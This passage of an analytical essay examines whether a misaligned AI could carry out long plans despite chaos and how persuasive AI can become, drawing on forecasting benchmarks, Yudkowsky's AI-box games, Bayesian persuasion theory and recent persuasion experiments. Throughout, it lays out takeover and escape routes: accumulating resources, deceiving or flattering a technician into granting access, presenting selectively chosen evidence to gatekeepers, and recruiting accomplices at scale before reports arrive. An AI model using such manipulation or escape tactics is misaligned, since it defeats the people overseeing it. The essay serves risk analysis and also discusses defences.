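A common reply to the argument from chaos is that a planner does not need to predict a system to control it. For example, a player at Heninger's table might be able to nudge the ball after every bounce, but set its position only to within a tenth of a millimetre. The ball would become unpredictable after about three bounces without nudges. But if each nudge brings the error back to a tenth of a millimetre, it grows to only about half a millimetre before the next one, and the player can guide the ball for as long as the game lasts. The player could even wait three bounces between nudges, because the error would reach only 12.5 millimetres, which is less than the radius of a disk. Waiting four bounces would be too long, because the error would exceed 6 centimetres.

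Quick correction can replace precise measurement. Engineers cannot predict the detailed motion of the turbulent plasma in a fusion reactor for long, but they can confine it with control systems that measure it and adjust the magnetic fields thousands of times a second. AI Impacts notes that people can already influence the weather a little by seeding clouds, although anyone who wanted to control it would have to adjust their interventions every day as new errors grew.

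Another method is to avoid the chaos. Heninger observes that professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and shoot it up a ramp that scores well and returns it safely. The twelve-bounce limit does not apply to a player who keeps the ball away from the disks, although Heninger takes this technique as support for a ceiling on skill.

Human history also counts against a strong reading of the argument, in which chaos rules out any plan lasting years. The Apollo programme took eight years from President Kennedy's announcement to the first Moon landing, and nobody in 1961 could have predicted the thousands of design changes, the fatal fire or the politics along the way. Engineers tested their designs and corrected them when they failed.

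A misaligned AI could plan in the same way. It could collect resources that would be useful whoever wins an election in six years, such as money, computing power and allies, instead of trying to forecast the winner. This is the instrumental convergence thesis applied to an uncertain world, and the less an agent knows about the future, the more it has to gain from resources that are useful in many futures. A human strategist might understand every step of such a plan. The AI's advantage would be in carrying out the steps better and reconsidering them more often. A system that thinks a hundred times as fast as people could revise its plan many times before a government committee met once.

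However, planning that relies on correction has drawbacks that the story about the keeper's tone of voice leaves out. A planner that could foresee everything could act once, almost invisibly, and then wait, but one that relies on correction has to keep watching and acting. It therefore needs continued access to the world, and each action gives people another chance to notice. It also often has to wait for feedback, because thinking faster does not make an election happen sooner. People, unlike a pinball, can resist being steered, for example by changing passwords, rotating staff or choosing at random which systems to inspect. The reply from feedback therefore supports a weaker form of the fourth premise, in which long plans are possible in an unpredictable world but are easier to notice and disrupt than the ones in the stories. People can stop such plans if they can cut the planner off from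 information or keep it from acting.

### Small advantages, many times over

Even if chaos leaves an AI only slightly better than people at each decision, its advantage could become large over many decisions. Someone who wins 51% of even bets has about a 73% chance of being ahead after 1,000 of them, and about 98% after 10,000. Resources can also compound, so an actor that starts level with its rivals and grows 1% a week faster will have about thirteen times their resources after five years.

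Financial markets are an obvious place to test AI forecasting. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander (2026) recounts meeting the founder of a start-up whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. That means doubling the money about every two weeks. Another founder claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes the founders, but people with successful start-ups are more likely to talk about their results than those who lost their stake, and a strategy that works with $35 may fail with $35 million because large bets move the price. The advantage also disappears once several traders use the same AI to find the same pricing mistakes.

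The arithmetic also holds only if there are many separate decisions and no single disaster. A company can make thousands of small bets on prices or advertisements, but a misaligned AI might get only one serious attempt to seize power, and a slight advantage helps little when everything depends on one attempt. The compounding argument is therefore stronger for an AI that slowly accumulates wealth and influence than for one that relies on a sudden strike.

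### How well AI forecasts

Forecasting tournaments measure prediction, one ingredient of planning. Entrants give probabilities for future events, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. The usual human standard is the superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record in such tournaments. *AIA Forecaster* (November 2025) reports that its system, which combines several forecasts of each event and corrects for known biases in language models, equalled superforecasters on a test called ForecastBench. The system did worse than the market on a harder set of questions from busy prediction markets. But combining its forecasts with the market's gave better results than the market alone, so its forecasts contained information that the market prices did not reflect.

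By July 2026 several systems had reached the same level. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* covers questions based on regularly updated data, such as economic statistics, where an AI can look up a lot of history. It also covers questions from prediction markets, which often require judgement about one-off events. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall and was the first to rank above their median forecast on the market questions.

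Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the institute last collected human forecasts for the test in 2024 and has since relied on a statistical adjustment. The institute acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round of human forecasts for the autumn.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids that problem by having people and bots compete on the same new questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from chance. Individually, four of the ten professionals still finished above every bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language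 models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions. De Neufville (2026) withdrew that judgement in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, when bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in a Metaculus tournament open to everyone. He has worked with an AI forecasting company, but the Metaculus results support his new view.

These results show that AI has risen very quickly to about the level of the best human forecasters, but not yet that it is better. ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price for its market questions, and Dominus (2026) checked whether any of the 527 forecasters on the test in August had beaten that price. None clearly had, after allowing for the number of comparisons, although Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median came close. Perhaps market prices are already near the ceiling for such questions, which would fit Barak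 and Edelman's argument and make a large gap between AI and humans hard to achieve. Or perhaps AI had only just caught up with market prices and will soon pass them. Dominus and the traders Alexander met might both be right, because traders can choose to bet only when a price looks wrong, while forecasters on the test have to answer every question.

The evidence is only weakly relevant to plans that last for years. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the questions with known answers are mostly those with the shortest horizons. In Metaculus's spring 2026 round, every scored question was settled by the end of May. Testing a five-year forecast takes five years, by which time the system that made it will be long out of date. Tournaments also test predictions of what will happen, whereas a planner has to think of possible actions and predict what would happen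 under each.

### Long tasks, games and simulated businesses

Carrying out a plan takes more than forecasting. The research organisation METR measures the length of the tasks an AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR found that the best system of early 2025 succeeded half the time on tasks, mostly in software, that take people around 50 minutes, and that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Newer systems can complete far longer tasks.

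The trend is strong evidence that AI systems are getting better at keeping to a goal, noticing mistakes and recovering from them, all of which planning by correction requires. But extending the trend to five-year tasks would not show that AI could carry out a five-year takeover, because the trend measures how much work a task involves rather than how far ahead the AI must plan. A task that takes a programmer a week may take an AI an hour, and during that hour the program doesn't change on its own, failed tests give instant feedback, and nothing in the program works to stop the AI.

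Meta's AI Cicero planned against human opponents in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate alliances and often break them. Over 40 games in an online league in 2022, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top tenth of those who had played more than once. Cicero successfully combined negotiation with strategy, but Diplomacy has fixed rules and a small map. A developer can also run the game millions of times for practice, which is impossible with real politics.

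Simulated businesses are closer to Barak and Edelman's AI chief executive. In Vending-Bench, which the company Andon Labs introduced in 2025, an AI runs an imaginary vending machine for months of simulated time, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. The best early models usually made a profit, but every model had some runs that failed. Some misread a delivery date or forgot an order, then drifted into irrelevant activity and rarely recovered. Later models have managed a simulated year much more steadily. The early failures had little to do with chaos, since a competent shopkeeper would have avoided them. The improvement is therefore evidence that AI is becoming a reliable manager, but much weaker evidence about whether it could be a brilliant one. Testing that would require AI-led firms to compete with well-advised human-led ones in a real market for several years.

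## Persuasion, manipulation and social engineering: how high is the ceiling?

Until machines can do everything themselves, a plan that goes against human wishes would need people to carry out parts of it. Bostrom's takeover story requires only one accomplice, while a plan to win an election or start a religion would require millions. Whether an AI could get that help depends on how far social skill can rise above human levels. Those who think it can rise a long way point to history's prophets and dictators. Sceptics reply that most attempts to change anyone's mind fail, and that greater intelligence would not alter that.

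### Kinds of influence

An AI without internet access might want a technician to connect it. It could argue, correctly, that access would speed up its medical research. This is honest persuasion, because the technician can examine the reasons and reject them. It could deceive the technician by falsely claiming that a manager has approved the connection. It could flatter a lonely technician for weeks until saying no felt like betraying a friend. This is manipulation, which bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning instead of engaging it. Or it could coerce the technician by threatening to reveal a secret.

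Social engineering means deceiving or pressing people into giving access, information or help that they should withhold. Falsely telling a technician that the manager has approved a connection is social engineering as well as deception, while a lie told to win a vote is only deception. Social engineering often requires changing very little in the victim's mind. The technician has to believe that the manager approved the connection, but doesn't have to like the AI, trust it or share its goals.

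Writers disagree about how broadly to define persuasion. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, limits the word to giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, also includes lying, emotional pressure and attempts to change what people want or pay attention to. The broader definition suits the argument about control better because a misaligned AI might have no reason to stay honest.

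True but selectively chosen facts are a hard case. If the technician asks about the AI's safety record, the AI might accurately describe forty tests that it passed and leave out three that it failed. The technician may reason perfectly well from these facts. Whether this is deception depends on what the technician understands about how the AI chose them. A jury can allow for a defence lawyer's selectiveness because it knows the lawyer will mention only what helps the client, but a technician who thinks the list is complete can't make the same allowance.

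Definitions of persuasion also differ on whether money and threats count. A commenter on *My brush with superhuman persuasion* concluded that blackmail and bribery are the most effective forms of persuasion, and that AI will therefore become vastly superhuman at it. Economists usually treat payments and threats as separate from persuasion. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) distinguishes changing people's incentives, through payment or threats for example, from making an action easier and from giving people information, and calls only the last of these persuasion. Linch excludes coercion and payment that take no skill, such as a robot pointing a gun. Blackmail usually does take skill, because the blackmailer has to find the secret and judge how the victim will react. The choice of definition greatly affects the ceiling. People do dangerous and illegal work for money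 every day, so an AI with a large bank account could get help without being more eloquent than an ordinary employer.

Linch's list also includes statements that become true because people believe them. If someone tells each general in an army that all the others support a coup, the claim may be false at first but true by the time the last general hears it. Checking the facts offers little protection, because the facts depend on what everyone else believes.

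### The AI-box games

In 2002 Yudkowsky used role-play to test whether an AI that could only talk could persuade a person to release it from confinement. One player played a superhuman AI sealed in a computer, and the other played the gatekeeper, the only one who could release it. They typed messages in a private chat for at least two hours. The gatekeeper could argue, ignore the arguments, drop out of character or keep refusing, but had to continue the conversation.

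The AI player could not offer real money or make real threats, and tricks did not count, because the gatekeeper had to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. Other rules helped the AI player. If the gatekeeper asked for a cure for cancer as proof of good faith, the AI player could supply one and decide it worked. The gatekeeper could not consult friends or insist on a committee. Yudkowsky wrote down most of these rules only after the second game, but says he had followed the ones that applied to the AI player in both games.

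Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July, and promised them $10 and $20 respectively if they kept him in. Both let him out. His later essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* describes three more games, played after people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won the first and lost the other two, then stopped playing because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

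Only the players know what they said, because the rules forbid them to reveal anything except the result. This is meant to stop sceptics from reading the winning argument and declaring that it would never have worked on them. Yudkowsky's only hint has been that he used no clever trick and "just did it the hard way".

Three wins in five games is weak evidence. Even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample, the result would be compatible with any true success rate from about 15% to 95%. They were far from random, since the first two took a close interest in the subject and doubted that even a superhuman AI could persuade them, while the last three seem to have been mainly curious. Only money depended on keeping the AI in. Outsiders also can't rule out that a gatekeeper chose to lose in order to draw attention to a real danger, a motive that would disappear if the AI were real. Yudkowsky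 himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

Other people have since played under similar rules. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes one loss. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reported a win in each role and proposed changes to the rules. These accounts have the same weaknesses, and people are more likely to write about a surprising game than a dull one.

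The games do count against the claim that a person who has firmly decided to refuse is certain to keep refusing. At least two people who were confident they would refuse gave in to an ordinary human within hours. A real superintelligence could have months and far more knowledge. But real guards could end the conversation, call a colleague or lack the authority to release anything.

How many people have to agree may matter more than how persuasive the AI is. Suppose an AI has a 60% chance of persuading each of five gatekeepers, independently of the others. Its chance of getting out is about 8% if all five must consent, but about 99% if any one of them can release it. The 8% figure may be too low, because an argument that works on one engineer may well work on the next. Yudkowsky suggested committee games as a variant of his AI-box experiment, and noted that where security was lax, a real AI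 might only need to persuade a night janitor with a phone.

### What would count as superhuman

Debates about persuasion often assume that a superhuman persuader would have to be irresistible. Linch, who writes for Forethought, offers a more modest standard. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026), an earlier essay by Linch, sets out four rough tiers:

| Tier | What it means |
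|---|---|
| Median human | As persuasive as an ordinary person |
| Median professional | As good as a typical salesperson at selling or a typical diplomat at negotiating |
| Peak human | As good as Bill Clinton at talking politics in person or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy |
| Superhuman | Meaningfully better than the peak in several important respects |

An AI in the top tier might still fail to persuade most people of most things. It would not need arguments that nobody could reject, or an input that hijacks the brain as malicious code hijacks a program. The standard is also much lower than Bostrom's social manipulation superpower, which on Grace's reading requires an AI to outdo the rest of civilisation combined. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI systems have already beaten skilled people in short text conversations,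 but that is only one of the abilities Linch has in mind.

### The case for a high ceiling

Some people have achieved extraordinary things mainly by influencing others. Hitler joined a party with a few dozen members in 1919 and was dictator of Germany fourteen years later. Muhammad began with his own family and friends and founded a religion that now has about two billion followers. We have no particular reason to think that the most persuasive person so far is the most persuasive thing physically possible.

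*Slightly super persuasion will do* uses careers such as Lenin's and Hitler's to argue that an AI could take over a country through human proxies. The AI would support many ambitious people and give more help to those who made progress. One objection is that the famous cases were mostly luck. A dictator usually seizes power only once, so there is no long record of results to show skill, as there is for a chess champion. If ten thousand people each had one chance in ten thousand of taking over a country, on average one would succeed by luck alone, and that person would look like a genius. The essay replies that Lenin and Hitler pursued power deliberately and wrote down their plans years in advance, which is hard to explain if skill played no part. Supporting many people also makes luck matter less, because the AI need not know beforehand who will be lucky. But the essay's examples of opportunity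 are wars and crises, and waiting for one would give people more time to discover what the AI was doing.

An AI would also have advantages that no human persuader has had. It might be close to both the best diplomat and the best comedian, and it could remember every conversation, never lose its temper and suit its approach to each listener. Tailoring may help less than people expect. Simon notes that in a very large experiment, AI systems became only slightly more persuasive when they adapted their messages to people's attitudes and demographics. Tailoring might work better if the AI had been someone's friend for three years than if it knew only their age and party, but that is much harder to test.

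Patience may be more valuable. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* describes a hypothetical politician whose AI has given excellent advice for months. Once, the politician ignored its advice and the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. The AI then reports that a long-standing adviser is secretly disloyal. A think-tank study and a stream of letters from voters support the claim, but the AI helped produce most of this evidence. When the politician asks for the other side, the AI presents that side's weakest points. It has told only one important lie, which is no stranger than many true things it has said.

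A commenter replied that politicians have always had technical advisers with their own agendas, and that democracies have survived them. The essay's defence is that human advisers never controlled most of what a politician read, and that the politician still did most of the important thinking. The commenter accepted that very capable AIs would create a strong temptation to defer to them, but thought the problem was deference rather than persuasion. The distinction matters little for the question of control, because a politician who acts on the AI's advice without checking it is doing what the AI wants, even if the AI gained that deference by being competent rather than unusually persuasive.

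An AI's largest advantage may be the number of people it can approach. A human con artist who approached five people a day would need more than five years to reach 10,000, while an AI running in many copies could reach them in an afternoon. If one person in a thousand agreed to a serious request, the AI would have ten accomplices. It would not need to be more persuasive than a human, because it would only have to find the people who are already receptive.

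However, the others may report the approach. Suppose one person in a hundred does, and a single report is enough to stop the AI. Reports are then ten times as common as agreements, so the chance that an agreement comes first is one in eleven. Holding more conversations does not improve those odds, unless the AI can hold them all before anyone reacts to the first report. The advantage of holding many conversations therefore depends on how quickly people act on warnings, and on whether the AI can pick out listeners who are likely to agree and unlikely to report it.

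### Dogs, toys and vigilance

Barak and Edelman doubt that superior intelligence would give an AI much of an advantage in social manipulation, as they do for long-term strategy. They appeal to the common experience of trying to take a bone from a dog or a toy from a child, where an advantage in intelligence quickly stops helping.

The comparison with children and dogs is weaker than it looks. Most parents eventually get the toy back by offering another one, making a game of tidying up or waiting until bedtime. People can also train a dog to drop a bone on command, though it takes weeks. A speech to the dog would fail because dogs, unlike adult humans, don't understand speeches. But the parent also controls the house, the toys and bedtime, so much of the success comes from power rather than persuasion. An AI that controlled little could use fewer of these methods.

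The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier makes a more thorough case for a low ceiling. His book *Not Born Yesterday* describes how people use mechanisms of "open vigilance" to decide what to believe. They compare a message with what they already think, look for good arguments, and ask whether the speaker is likely to know the truth and has their interests at heart. According to *Why people are not as gullible as we think*, a summary of the book, virtually all attempts at mass persuasion by religious leaders, politicians and advertisers fail.

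Harkness (2020) recounts that whenever people asked Mercier about flat-earthers and Nazi voters, as they often did, he went back to the research to check whether he had missed a counterexample. He concluded that Nazi propaganda and Hitler's speeches won over few people, and that even vocal flat-earthers keep the belief separate from their other beliefs. If he is right, Hitler's career is poor evidence for superhuman persuasion.

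But Hitler did not need to persuade most Germans. The Nazis' best result in a free election was 37%, in July 1932. He became chancellor the following January because a few conservative politicians, who believed they could control him, persuaded the president to appoint him. Even if mass persuasion has a low ceiling, then, someone can gain great power by winning over a minority and a few well-placed people. *Book Review*, an assessment of Mercier's book on the blog Traditions of Conflict, agrees that writers have greatly exaggerated people's gullibility, but does not accept that deception is therefore rare or unsuccessful.

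Vigilance might also fail against an AI that has earned trust. Listeners can reasonably judge a speaker by competence, good reasons and a record of being right, but a misaligned AI could do well on all three. Listeners would also need to know whether the AI aims to serve their interests, and nobody yet has a reliable way to check that.

A commenter on *Slightly super persuasion will do* argues that evolution may have brought humans much closer to the ceiling in persuasion than in mathematics, because persuading others has helped people survive and have children for a very long time, while proving theorems has not. This is a good reason to expect superhuman mathematics before superhuman persuasion, but a weaker reason to expect no superhuman persuasion at all. Evolution also made humans good at running long distances, and cars are still faster. People's defences also evolved against other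 humans, who get tired and can talk to only a few people at once.

Simon objects that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. Researchers pay participants to listen, but a stranger on the internet usually can't. This objection applies less to an assistant that people choose to consult every day.

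### Can an AI simulate the person it is talking to?

An AI might try to make its persuasion irresistible by building an exact simulation of a person's brain, testing thousands of sentences on it and then saying the one that worked. AI Impacts argues that chaos rules this out. Small errors in neural activity typically grow on a timescale of less than a second. Where a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate copy that physics allows would stop matching the original after about a second. AI Impacts infers that emulation probably won't reach the ceiling on persuasion, and that the ceiling may be fairly low. It also doubts that a particular image or text could hijack a brain whose response to it is unpredictable.

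The same argument undermines a stranger threat. Some writers imagine a superintelligence that simulates many copies of its gatekeeper and promises to torture them unless the gatekeeper obeys. Since the gatekeeper might be one of the copies, obeying would seem safer. The threat works only if the copies are so accurate that the gatekeeper can't rule out being one.

AI Impacts accepts that people are still often predictable. Parts of the brain may not be chaotic, and chaotic parts can have stable averages. Someone who has refused meat for twenty years will almost certainly refuse it tonight, whatever their individual neurons do. People also predict one another by imagining themselves in the other's place, which works because human brains are alike. AI Impacts suggests that an AI with a very different structure might be worse at this, although language models learn from an enormous record of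 how people respond to one another.

Persuaders have never needed exact simulations of their audience. An advertiser can compare two messages by showing each to a different group and counting the replies. If one message persuades 3% of people and the other 4%, about 5,000 people in each group are usually enough to tell them apart. A commenter on *Cognitive security as an AI safety cause area* notes that a company seeking short-term reactions can experiment directly on its users, so simulating them would add little.

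This method suits mass persuasion much better than persuading a single gatekeeper. A company with a hundred million users could run the test in minutes, while an AI with one gatekeeper could not run it at all. The AI would have to rely on its general knowledge of people and correct its guesses after each of the gatekeeper's replies. The argument from chaos is therefore strong against the idea that a single perfect sentence could persuade someone, but much weaker against persuasion through a long conversation.

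### The prosecutor and the judge

Economists have worked out exactly how much a persuader can gain from a perfectly rational listener. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the standard example, in which a prosecutor wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible. The judge wants to convict only the guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, such as which tests to order and which witnesses to call, but must report the results honestly. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, and why.

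With no evidence, the judge acquits everyone, because a 30% chance of guilt is below the 50% needed to convict. With a perfect investigation, the judge would convict the 30 guilty defendants in every hundred. The prosecutor can get more convictions with a less accurate one. Suppose the investigation incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones, and clears the other 40. An incriminated defendant is then exactly 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts all 60. Half the people convicted are innocent, although nobody has lied and the judge has made no mistake.

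No strategy can do better than 60. Because the judge reasons correctly, the probabilities of guilt that she assigns to the hundred defendants must add up on average to 30, the number who are really guilty. Each conviction requires a probability of at least one half, and 30 divided by one half is 60. In general,

chance of success ≤ starting belief / belief required to act

up to a maximum of 100%. A more intelligent prosecutor might be better at designing an investigation that gets close to 60%, but could not exceed it. Patience would not help either. Kamenica explains that a prosecutor who orders more tests after seeing the first results gains nothing, because the whole sequence counts as one investigation that the prosecutor could have planned at the start.

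The formula can be reassuring when applied to a gatekeeper. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that releasing an AI is safe, and who would release it only if 95% sure it was safe, will release it at most about 1% of the time. This limit holds however intelligent the AI is, provided the gatekeeper is as rational as the judge and knows how the AI selects its evidence.

### How real people differ from the judge

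Real people seldom know how a persuader has chosen the evidence. Suppose the judge wrongly believes that the investigation never incriminates an innocent person. The prosecutor could then use an investigation that incriminates everyone, and the judge would convict all one hundred defendants. The prosecutor would not need to say anything false about the results. The judge's mistake is a more extreme form of the technician's mistake about the safety tests.

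Real persuaders can also hide results. The prosecutor in the example must disclose evidence that favours the defendant, as the United States Supreme Court has required since *Brady v. Maryland* in 1963. A misaligned AI would be under no such rule unless people could enforce one. A fully rational listener would treat a missing test result as a bad sign, but a busy one might not notice it was missing.

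The limit also depends on the judge's aims staying the same. If the prosecutor could make the judge so afraid of freeing criminals that she convicted at a 30% probability of guilt instead of 50%, she would convict everyone without seeing any evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow exclude payments, and their formula does not cover friendship, flattery or fear, which change what people want rather than what they believe.

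Perfect rationality protects people less when a persuader can approach several of them separately. Suppose three judges hear the same cases without comparing notes, and each decides only on the evidence they have seen. For every seven innocent defendants, the prosecutor could arrange for the first judge to see incriminating results about three, the second about another three, and the third about the remaining one and two of the other six. Each judge finds that half of all incriminating results are correct, yet at least one judge votes to convict every defendant, guilty or innocent. The judges would discover the pattern at once if they shared their evidence. An AI that needs only one accomplice is like a prosecutor who needs only one vote to convict.

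In *Bayesian persuasion*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli applies the theory to persuasive AI. An exact calculation would require a list of all the possible states of the world, which Tadepalli expects to be practically impossible to make in most real cases. Language models can still learn to choose evidence strategically. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had models try to change a listener's opinion on controversial topics. Stronger models shifted its opinion more, and reinforcement learning made a small model about as persuasive as much larger ones. But the listener was another language model, and the 45 human participants only judged whether its changes of mind were reasonable. The experiment is good evidence that developers can train this skill cheaply, but weak evidence of how well it works on people.

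People are also harder to persuade than the judge in one respect: they can decide in advance to ignore the evidence, which the judge always follows. A gatekeeper who refuses every request, whatever the AI says, is a poor reasoner by the theory's standards but gives the AI no chance. The drawback is that this gatekeeper would also refuse a safe AI that could cure diseases. Such a resolution is hard to keep, as Yudkowsky's first two opponents discovered. Organisations can make this easier by giving the person who talks to the AI no power to release it.

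## What experiments and incidents show about AI persuasion

Language models let researchers measure AI persuasion on real people instead of inferring its limits from role-play and history. Early results suggested that AI was about as persuasive as a person. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies that compared the two directly, with 17,422 participants in all. The AI and human averages differed by 0.02 standard deviations, a measure of the spread of individual results. This difference, known as Hedges' g, was far too small to distinguish from zero.

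The results behind that average varied widely, and about three quarters of the variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. Five of the twelve comparisons used older models, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven tested a single written message instead of a conversation. Hölbling and colleagues found that the model, the type of conversation and the subject together explained 82% of the variation between studies. But with only twelve results, three factors could fit them well by chance, and none was significant on its own.

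Newer studies mostly test conversations with stronger models, and they show a clearer advantage for AI. The format seems to matter. According to Bocconi University, an experiment published in March 2025 compared single messages from 24 models and gave little reason to expect that making models bigger would, by itself, make them much more persuasive. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has since reported on conversations between 19 models and more than 76,000 people about over 700 political issues. Simon adds that these conversations were 41% to 52% more effective than a static message, depending on the model. However, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

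Training models specifically to persuade made more difference than increasing their size. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that in the institute's experiments, such training made a model up to 50% more persuasive, while each tenfold increase in computing power added about 1.6 percentage points of persuasion. The strongest combination of methods moved opinions by an estimated 16 points on average, and by 26 points among people who had disagreed, but it also made the models less accurate.

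### Champion debaters against chatbots

In the most demanding comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than skilled people. They ran four preregistered experiments, recording their plans before collecting data, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for around 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

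| Human persuaders | Change in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters chose the issues, did an average of eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Even so, none of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was higher than the AI's average. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human.

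The set-up favoured AI in some ways. The human persuaders had to use text chat, whereas debaters train to win over judges with speeches and canvassers usually meet people face to face. The chat platform also stopped them from pasting prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply. Every persuader was a stranger, so the result may not apply to persuasion by a doctor or an old friend.

### Why the AI won

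Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's view, and could check what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but they did not become significantly more persuasive. They trailed the AI's results in the same experiment by 4.1 points, compared with 6.0 before the coaching.

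The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it no longer did better than the coached debaters.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI won because it could fit more claims into a conversation. It made about 37 checkable claims at full speed and about 12 at human speed. Across all the human and AI groups, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion. This is weaker evidence than the speed experiment, because we can't tell from a correlation how the claims work. Each one might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include one that appeals to a particular reader, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

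In these experiments, false claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people whose partner made more false claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had lied. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, considers it good news that AI persuades people with evidence and argument, but that would be reassuring only if people could tell good evidence from bad.

If volume is the explanation, the advantage may not grow much further. Six messages of 294 words take an average adult about seven minutes to read, already half of a 14-minute conversation. A superintelligence could write faster, but it would still be limited by how fast people read. The full-speed AI made three times as many claims as the slowed one and gained 4.2 points, so at that rate doubling the number again would add less than three. A much stronger persuader would need better claims, or a method other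 than making more of them.

### Persuading without reading minds

A better method might be to work out what a particular person knows and wants, and then choose what to tell them. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, tested whether o3, a model OpenAI released in 2025, could do this. In their game, a persuader tries to get another player to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. The other player lacks four of the nine relevant facts and initially prefers a different proposal. Learning two particular missing facts would win that player over, but learning all four would lead them to the third proposal, so the persuader has to disclose those two and withhold the others.

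The persuader can see what the other player knows and values in the "revealed" version, but has to find out by asking in the "hidden" version. In the first experiment, the other player was a simple program that answered questions honestly but volunteered nothing, and only relevant facts could change its choice. The second experiment used people with assigned values, and the third used people with their own values.

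| Who the persuader faced | Humans, hidden | o3, hidden | Humans, revealed | o3, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rational program | 29% | 6% | 22% | 65% |
| People with assigned values | 34% | 51% | 35% | 66% |
| People with their own values | 37% | 43% | 54% | 94% |

Against the program, o3 did very badly unless it was shown what the other player knew and wanted. Against people, it did at least as well as human persuaders in every version, although its leads in the versions that hid this information could be due to chance, and the 94% figure comes from only 18 games. In the hidden version of the second experiment, o3 asked what the other player knew or wanted less than once every two games, but it disclosed more than twice as many facts as human persuaders did.

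Part of the explanation is harmless, because people volunteered information that the program did not reveal, and they often accepted the persuader's proposal when it suited them equally well. In the second experiment, they almost never made a worse choice than the program would have made with the same information. So an AI can persuade cooperative strangers without understanding them well. But o3 was much worse than humans at persuading the program, and an engineer who follows a rule to tell an AI as little as possible would be more like the program. Later models may be better at asking the right questions.

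### From opinions to actions

Changing someone's answer on a 100-point scale is very different from getting them to hand over a password. The fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues measured what people did with money. Eighteen canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children competed with an AI to persuade people to give the charity some or all of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3% of the bonus and the canvassers by 6.6%, a difference of about 15 pence per person. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, so most of the AI's advantage came from larger gifts.

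The AI was therefore more than three times as effective as professionals working for a cause they knew well. But Linch objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may be weak evidence about real donations. When the researchers offered the same people a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, they detected no lasting effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

Signing a petition takes a little more commitment. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with a total of 14,779 British adults. AI systems talked to people for about seven minutes about real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points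 in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their views, but it increased signatures least of the eight approaches in the second experiment (16.2 points). A mixture of all the approaches increased them most (23.7 points). The researchers found no correlation between effects on opinions and effects on behaviour, but with only 15 conditions to compare in one experiment and eight in the other, they could easily have missed a moderate one.

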